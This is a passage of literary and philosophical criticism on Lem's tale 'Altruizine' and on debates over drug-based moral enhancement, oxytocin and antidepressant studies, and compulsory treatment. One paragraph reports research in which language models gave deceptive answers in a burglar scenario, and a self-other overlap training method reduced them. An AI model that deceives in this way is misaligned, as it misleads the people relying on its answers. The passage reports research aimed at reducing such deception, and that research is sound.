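In a passage Gräfrath quotes, Klapaucius replies that Trurl would first have to prove that not existing is worse in every way than existing, since existence is not always pleasant. He adds that the new beings' happiness could not make up for anyone else's misery, past or present, just as a calm day does not mean that there was no storm the day before. The simulated being had said something similar when it explained why its people create no new universes. They could not do it for the sake of the creatures inside, because those creatures do not exist yet and so have no good for anyone to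 pursue.

Anyone who judges a world by its total happiness would side with Trurl, since every cheerful new creature adds to the total. Gräfrath thinks Klapaucius's second reply rejects this way of judging, and he is probably right. Klapaucius thinks happiness is owed to the particular people who are suffering, and Trurl would be giving it to new creatures instead.

Trurl tries anyway and fails. According to Gräfrath, Lem later remarked that the technological utopias in his fiction always turned into anti-utopias. In the twenty-first voyage of *The Star Diaries*, for example, a society uses genetic engineering with the best intentions, but the results are gruesome.

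### Other ways to improve people

Some of Lem's novels describe methods that work better than Altruizine. Kobiela (2022), in *Betryzacja i etykosfera*, compares two of them as fictional versions of what Lem called the technology of ethics, the use of science to build a better society. One is betrization, in *Return from the Stars* (1961), a procedure that everyone undergoes and that ends violence by removing the capacity for it. The hero, an astronaut who left Earth before the procedure existed, comes home to people who are gentle and comfortable, see no point in risking their lives in space, and are rather afraid of him. He belongs to the humanity that betrization replaced, and because the procedure works as promised, it raises the H.P.L.D.'s objection about replacing people more sharply than a failure could.

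The other is the ethicosphere in *Wizja lokalna* (1982), where swarms of tiny machines fill the surroundings and stop people from physically harming one another. The machines don't alter people's minds, which would be psychic murder, so someone who wants to hurt his neighbour still wants to.

*The Futurological Congress* (1971) is closer to "Altruizine", because its drugs act on feeling and one of them is spread through a hotel's tap water. But these drugs produce goodwill directly, without making anyone share a neighbour's pain. The authorities use them against unrest, even dropping bombs that fill people with love for their neighbours. Later the hero hallucinates a future in which drugs hide from people how poor and crowded their world has become. Bonhomius was foolish but meant well, whereas the supplier here benefits from everyone's contentment, which also makes people less likely to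 question what they are drinking.

### Is Lem a pessimist?

Gräfrath discusses "Altruizine" and its sequel at more length than most critics, and he reads them as evidence that Lem shared the outlook of Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century German philosopher who thought life swings between want and boredom. He finds the same idea in another *Cyberiad* story, in which Trurl visits a planet where nobody does any work. Machines force kindnesses on him, and he meets the last philosopher, who is hiding from the general bliss in a cave. Trurl and the philosopher conclude that the planet needs huge shields to keep happiness out and a machine to make life less perfect and more complicated, which Gräfrath notes is a technological cure for too much technology.

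Some evidence for this comes from outside the fiction. Lem considered himself an admirer of Schopenhauer, though in a 1980 essay he gave the impression that the best way to admire the work was not to take it as serious philosophy. He explicitly praised Schopenhauer as a philosopher only later. Gräfrath concludes that Lem recommended caution when in doubt, since radical steps usually make things worse.

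Schopenhauer's view of compassion fits the tale less easily than the rest of his philosophy. He thought that compassion was the basis of all morality and consisted in feeling another person's suffering. If Gräfrath is right to call the drug's effect forced compassion, "Altruizine" seems to mock this view. But Schopenhauer also insisted that a compassionate person knows all along that the pain is the other's and feels it as the other's, whereas the men who pull the old man's teeth feel it as their own. Schopenhauer would have agreed with Batson on this point, and the story need not have changed his mind.

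Gräfrath also quotes Schopenhauer's explanation for why fictional utopias go wrong. According to Schopenhauer, a story or a play can show people struggling for happiness but never lasting happiness, because it doesn't exist. A less gloomy reader could agree that stories show only the struggle, but say this is because contented people make dull stories. The failures in Lem's fiction would then be weak evidence about happiness, because a comic writer would have needed them anyway.

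Rothfork blames engineering more than life itself. He writes about the *Cyberiad* as a whole and borrows only a line from "Altruizine", but his argument about another story, in which Trurl pretends to have built a machine that grants every wish, applies here too. Rothfork argues that technology cannot make people tranquil because their wishes come from the body and the unconscious, which are poorly understood. He adds that we will learn what technology can do only when it has remade people in its own image. This is close to the H.P.L.D.'s second and third steps, but Rothfork's conclusion is milder. He thinks the *Cyberiad* shows that engineering defeats itself without humanistic guidance, which leaves open the possibility that engineering with such guidance might do some good. He also finds no despair in the book's humor.

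Lem's own remarks partly support each reading. In a 1996 interview that Gräfrath quotes, he said that no technological development could resolve the conflicts of a free society in which people no longer share any overriding idea. Yet he kept proposing technical remedies, including an ethicosphere as a defence against terrorism. He compared *Summa technologiae* (1964), his main work on future technology, to a climbing handbook, which describes routes up a mountain without ordering anyone to take them. A complete pessimist would be unlikely to have written such a book. Gräfrath suggests that Lem wanted to warn against utopians while still examining anything that might save humanity.

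### Happiness by decree

Lem wrote these stories in a communist state that promised its citizens a happy future, so it is natural to read them as satire on that promise. His life gives this reading some support. In the late 1940s he read the latest American science at a seminar in Kraków, until the authorities closed it. As a young novelist he negotiated at length with editors who wanted socialist realism. His *Dialogues* (1957) criticised central planning.

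The clearest satire of this kind in the *Cyberiad* is in "The Trap of Gargantius". One of its two kings has a theory of universal happiness based on the idea that people are cheerful because they laugh, so he makes his subjects repeat aloud, for their own good, that everything is going splendidly. He replaces "Good day" with "How wonderful" as the official greeting, and is touched when crowds shout it as his carriage passes. Polish readers in 1965 would have recognized what Lem was satirizing without an explanation.

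"Altruizine" is harder to read as being about one government. The H.P.L.D.'s warning about forcing happiness on people fits a party that claims to know where history is going. But the people who burn libertines seem to come from Church history, and the glass boxes full of murders look very much like television. Bonhomius has no party, no plan for society and no power to punish anyone. The state appears in the tale mainly as the secret police who catch him.

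## What does the tale teach about changing people's values for their own good?

Bonhomius makes so many mistakes that a reader could reasonably blame him rather than his idea. He asks nobody's permission, doesn't tell the people in his first trial that they are in one, and runs the second on a whole city. He forgets about animals, has no way of stopping the drug once people have drunk it, and can't feel its effects himself. If the tale is a warning about changing people for their own good, it should still hold when the benefactor is competent, so it matters which of these faults a better planner could have avoided.

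### A better drug

The problems involving animals are the easiest to fix. A chemist could presumably make the drug act only on people. The vet could then deliver the calf, and nobody would jump out of a window because a cat had caught a mouse, but the change wouldn't help the widow or the old man with the rotten tooth.

Testing is nearly as easy. Bonhomius ran a trial but blamed the result on the cow. A second small trial, with one unhappy volunteer and a few neighbours, would probably have shown him that the cow wasn't the cause.

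Whether an off switch would improve the drug depends on who controls it. If people could turn the drug off for themselves, they would leave it on for weddings and turn it off for funerals, and the widow would be no better off than before. In the tale, Bonhomius drops forty kilograms of the drug into a river and goes to bed. If he had held the switch, he could have ended the disaster on the first night, but only if he had been awake and willing to admit he was wrong.

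Bonhomius's immunity to the drug is a stranger fault. If he had shared the cow's labour pains, he might never have gone on to the city, though he might also have fled like the vet and helped no one. Łebkowska compares him with the androids in Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), who cannot empathise and whom the authorities try to identify by their lack of empathy. She thinks both works put empathy first in defining what is human. But Bonhomius is also the only character in the city who sets out to do good to strangers, and he shares nobody's feelings. Lem may not have intended it, but Bonhomius is a fair example of compassion without shared feeling.

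The remaining problem is consent, which chemistry cannot solve. A volunteer could not consent for himself alone, because everyone else would feel his toothache too. The whole town would have to agree, and keep agreeing as people fell ill and died. The widow, for example, might well have agreed while her husband was alive and changed her mind after he died.

Kobiela makes a similar "better drug" objection to betrization, the compulsory procedure in *Return from the Stars*. It reduces aggressive drives by 80 to 88% and the willingness to risk one's own life by 87% on average. Much of what the returning astronaut dislikes, such as the end of dangerous exploration, comes from the second effect. Kobiela doubts that the two effects have to occur together. If they don't, scientists could design a narrower procedure that removed aggression but left people willing to risk their lives, and the novel's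 case against betrization would be much weaker. But the procedure would still be compulsory, and doctors would carry it out early in life, before people could consent to it.

### What the drug leaves alone

The drug in "Altruizine" leaves people's beliefs and characters as they were, so strictly speaking the tale is not about changing their values. It is better evidence about incentives. According to the label in Kandel's English version of Lem, the drug copies "mental states" as well as sensations and emotions, but nobody in the tale seems to pick up a neighbour's opinions or loyalties. A law that fined everyone whenever a neighbour was sad would have much the same effect, and the widow would probably still end up leaving town.

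The few people who have used the tale as a parable don't usually put it this way. Gabe Habash's *Six Fictional Drugs With Unintended Side Effects* (2011), a list for the magazine *Publishers Weekly*, puts Altruizine first among drugs meant to improve the world, and gives its side effect as making people "too altruistic". That description doesn't fit people who stone a widow to get rid of her grief. Gräfrath uses the tale as a warning against utopian projects in general. Łebkowska notes that in Poland, Anna Saignes took the title of a 2019 essay on Lem and the French novelist Michel Houellebecq from the drug's label, which promises community and deep sympathy. Łebkowska agrees with Saignes that *The Futurological Congress* shows no faith in a community built on emotions, but adds that the emotions in that novel are artificial.

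In *The Future of AI*, Krzanowski and Polak (2021) read five other *Cyberiad* stories as warnings about societies that hand control of their lives to AI. In one, Trurl's machine can make anything whose name begins with "n", and when somebody orders it to make nothing, it starts removing the universe. Nobody seems to have applied "Altruizine" to AI.

The nearest thing to the drug in AI research is probably a training method called self-other overlap. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), researchers run a language model on a prompt about itself and a matching prompt about someone else, then adjust the model to shrink the difference in its internal activity between the two. They tested three models on a story in which a burglar asks which room to go to, and counted an answer as deceptive if it sent him to the room with the cheap object. After the training,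 deceptive answers fell from about 74% to 17% in the smallest model, and from 100% to below 10% in the other two. Like Altruizine, the method is meant to improve behaviour by weakening the distinction between self and other. Unlike Altruizine, it passes no feeling from one individual to another, and the researchers could test each retrained model on 250 examples before anyone had to rely on it.

### The case for changing people's motives

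The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu want to change people's moral psychology, which Altruizine leaves alone. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012) they argue that it evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care a great deal about family and friends, much less about strangers and hardly at all about large numbers of people. They worry more about next week than the next century, and feel guiltier about harm they do than harm they fail to prevent. These habits served small bands of hunters well enough, but now a few people can kill millions with modern weapons, and billions can jointly wreck the climate without any of them feeling responsible.

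Persson and Savulescu add that it is easier to do harm than good. A driver can kill several people in a moment, but can rarely save as many. Kobiela quotes a similar thought from a philosopher in Lem's *Wizja lokalna*, who calls the world unjust because it is easier to destroy than to create, to torment than to make happy, and to kill than to bring to life. Lem told an interviewer that he was ready to defend the view that the world is unfriendly, though he did not accept everything his philosopher said. He therefore starts from much the same premise as Persson and Savulescu, and disagrees with them mainly about whether anyone can be trusted with the remedy.

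Persson and Savulescu think moral education, the traditional remedy, is too slow by itself. They want scientists to look for biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. Herrera Guevara (2022), in *El biomejoramiento moral y su relación con la ética y la justicia*, picks out two examples they offer as signs that biological manipulation can have moral effects. One is a nasal spray of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. The other is SSRIs, antidepressants that raise the activity of the brain chemical serotonin. Persson and Savulescu think these drugs make people fairer and more willing to cooperate.

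Altruizine would be useless to them even if it worked as advertised, since nobody in Lem's city would feel a drought on another continent.

### Do such drugs work?

In *Oxytocin Increases Trust in Humans*, Kosfeld and colleagues (2005) gave men either oxytocin or a placebo and had them play a game for money. Each player could send money to a stranger. The experimenters tripled it, and the stranger then decided how much, if any, to return. Of the 29 men who took oxytocin, 13 sent everything they had, compared with 6 of the 29 on placebo. In *A Registered Replication Study on Oxytocin and Trust*, Declerck and colleagues (2020) ran a larger version with 677 participants and found no overall effect on trust. Ernst Fehr worked on both studies, so the failure to replicate is hard to blame on researchers hostile to the original finding.

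The antidepressant result is more interesting here because it measures how much money people would give up to spare someone else pain. In 2015 Molly Crockett and colleagues offered volunteers money in exchange for electric shocks, delivered either to themselves or to an anonymous stranger. On a placebo, people would give up about 35 pence to spare themselves one shock and 44 pence to spare the stranger one. After a single dose of the SSRI citalopram, they would give up about 60 and 73 pence.

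So citalopram did make people less willing to hurt a stranger for money, but it made them less willing to hurt themselves by almost the same proportion. With or without the drug, they would pay about a quarter more to prevent a stranger's shock than their own (26% more on placebo and 22% more on citalopram). The drug seems to have made people more averse to pain in general without making them any less selfish. This looks like kindness in a laboratory because the volunteers could only pay to prevent the stranger's pain and couldn't make the stranger leave town.

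Neither experiment shows that a drug can make voters care about distant strangers or future generations. The citalopram study measured the effects of one dose, not changes in a person's politics over several decades. Persson and Savulescu can accept this, since they ask for more research and don't claim to have such a drug already. But the evidence gives governments no reason to plan on having one.

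### Who would decide?

Herrera Guevara's main objection would apply even if a good drug existed: she argues that Persson and Savulescu confuse justice with the good. She uses "justice" to mean rules that citizens can defend to one another whatever else they believe, and a state may enforce such rules. A conception of the good is a person's view of how to live, and she thinks a democratic state should let people disagree about that. To deal with climate change, she would have philosophers work out what people owe to future generations and other species and then persuade the public, whereas Persson and Savulescu would have the public internalise a moral doctrine with the help of drugs.

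She supports this partly by counting words. The English edition of their book uses "moral" 475 times and "ethics" only 28 times, mostly in its bibliography and in mentions of an Oxford research foundation. This doesn't prove much, because English-speaking philosophers often use the two words interchangeably. She does better with her practical questions about who would decide which people are morally unfit, at what age treatment would start, and whether a voter who worries about the environment but takes bribes would need treatment.

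Herrera Guevara then turns to Lem's *The Futurological Congress*, not to "Altruizine". She reads the novel as an exaggerated, sarcastic answer to Persson and Savulescu, though it appeared forty years before their book. The parallel is sometimes very close. In the drugged world of 2039, the hero learns that humanity used to be torn between an old brain inherited from animals and a newer one, and that chemistry has reconciled the two. Only a few insiders see how things really are. Herrera Guevara grants that this is a caricature, but she quotes the German philosophers Adorno and Horkheimer, who said that only exaggeration is true.

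The comparison fits the means better than the ends. Lem's rulers use drugs to stop people noticing that the world is falling apart, whereas Persson and Savulescu want people to notice and act. If their treatment worked, it would make citizens harder to pacify. "Altruizine" might have served her better, since she also asks whether a state could ever legislate for a value such as empathy. In that tale, a benefactor tries to spread empathy and fails, even though he doesn't lie to anyone about the world.

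Lem hardly exaggerated the means of changing people's values, however. In a 2008 article, Persson and Savulescu wrote that safe moral enhancements, if anyone developed them, should be obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water, because the people who most need them are the least likely to ask for them. Parker Crutchfield went further in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019), arguing that a state that makes everyone take the treatment would do better not to tell them. Bonhomius, who wanted to be an anonymous benefactor, did more or less what these philosophers later defended when he put his powder down a well, but he hadn't tested whether it was safe.

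The British philosopher John Harris thinks moral enhancement of this kind threatens freedom. Savulescu and Persson imagine a "God Machine" that detects when somebody is about to do something terrible and changes the person's mind. Harris sees it as a kind of moral dictatorship. Michael Hauskeller, whom Herrera Guevara also cites, would rather have moral chaos with freedom than have people forced to be good.

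Persson and Savulescu reply that a drug which strengthened sympathy would not turn anyone into a puppet. Treated people would help others for the same reasons as people who are kind by nature, and nobody thinks such people are unfree. They also say that freedom is only one value among several and that preventing mass murder may be worth some loss of it. The first reply is good, but it addresses only what people are like after the treatment, not whether they were free to refuse it. It also wouldn't apply to Altruizine, whose victims act under something closer to torture.

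Szutta (2023) has a different worry. In *O pewnej intuicji na temat nabywania cnoty*, he argues that virtue deserves more respect when people reach it through their own decisions and efforts, because they have then partly made themselves who they are. Lem's H.P.L.D. would have agreed, having said that a civilisation should owe its good and its evil to itself. But this is a reason for people who are improving themselves to prefer the hard way. The widow would presumably rather have neighbours made kind by a pill than neighbours still trying to become kind.

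### Side effects on everyone else

The disasters in Lem's tale come mostly from what people do to one another under the drug, so trials on individuals could easily miss such harms. According to Herrera Guevara, James Hughes worries about the individual patient and asks whether too much oxytocin might make someone so altruistic that he ruins himself. João Fabiano is more concerned with groups.

In *The Fragility of Moral Traits to Technological Interventions* (2021), Fabiano argues that even a drug that makes people cooperate more, which looks like the safest possible improvement, could do harm. Many of the worst things people do, such as fighting wars, require a great deal of cooperation. If everyone became more loyal to their own side, the sides might get on worse than before, and conflict between groups is one of the main problems that moral enhancement is meant to solve. Experiments by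 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues in 2010 also suggest this risk. Men who had taken oxytocin were more generous to their own group and, when they felt threatened, readier to act against a rival one. Later problems with oxytocin research call for caution about this result, but Fabiano's argument doesn't depend on that hormone.

His point also applies to Lem's city, where people cooperate quite well to pull the old man's teeth or drive out the widow. The drug gives them a common interest, and they pursue it together, harming whoever is in the way.

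Persson and Savulescu answer worries about side effects by arguing that leaving human nature alone is dangerous too. If unimproved people are likely to destroy themselves with the weapons they already have, caution doesn't automatically favour doing nothing. This is a strong argument for research, and perhaps for letting volunteers try a treatment that has done well in trials. It is a weaker argument for treating everyone, since a hidden fault would then affect everyone at once, including the people who would have to fix it. Unimproved people would also have to design and hand out the treatment, as Persson and Savulescu acknowledge.

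Fabiano thinks the most serious danger comes from changes to people's desires about what to desire. Someone who has become more willing to modify himself may then choose further modifications, and each change makes the next more attractive and the first harder to regret. Altruizine doesn't have this effect. The townspeople hate what is happening to them and would take an antidote at once if Bonhomius had brought one. But betrized people in *Return from the Stars* don't want to be changed back, and only an astronaut who was away when the procedure was introduced asks whether they have lost anything.
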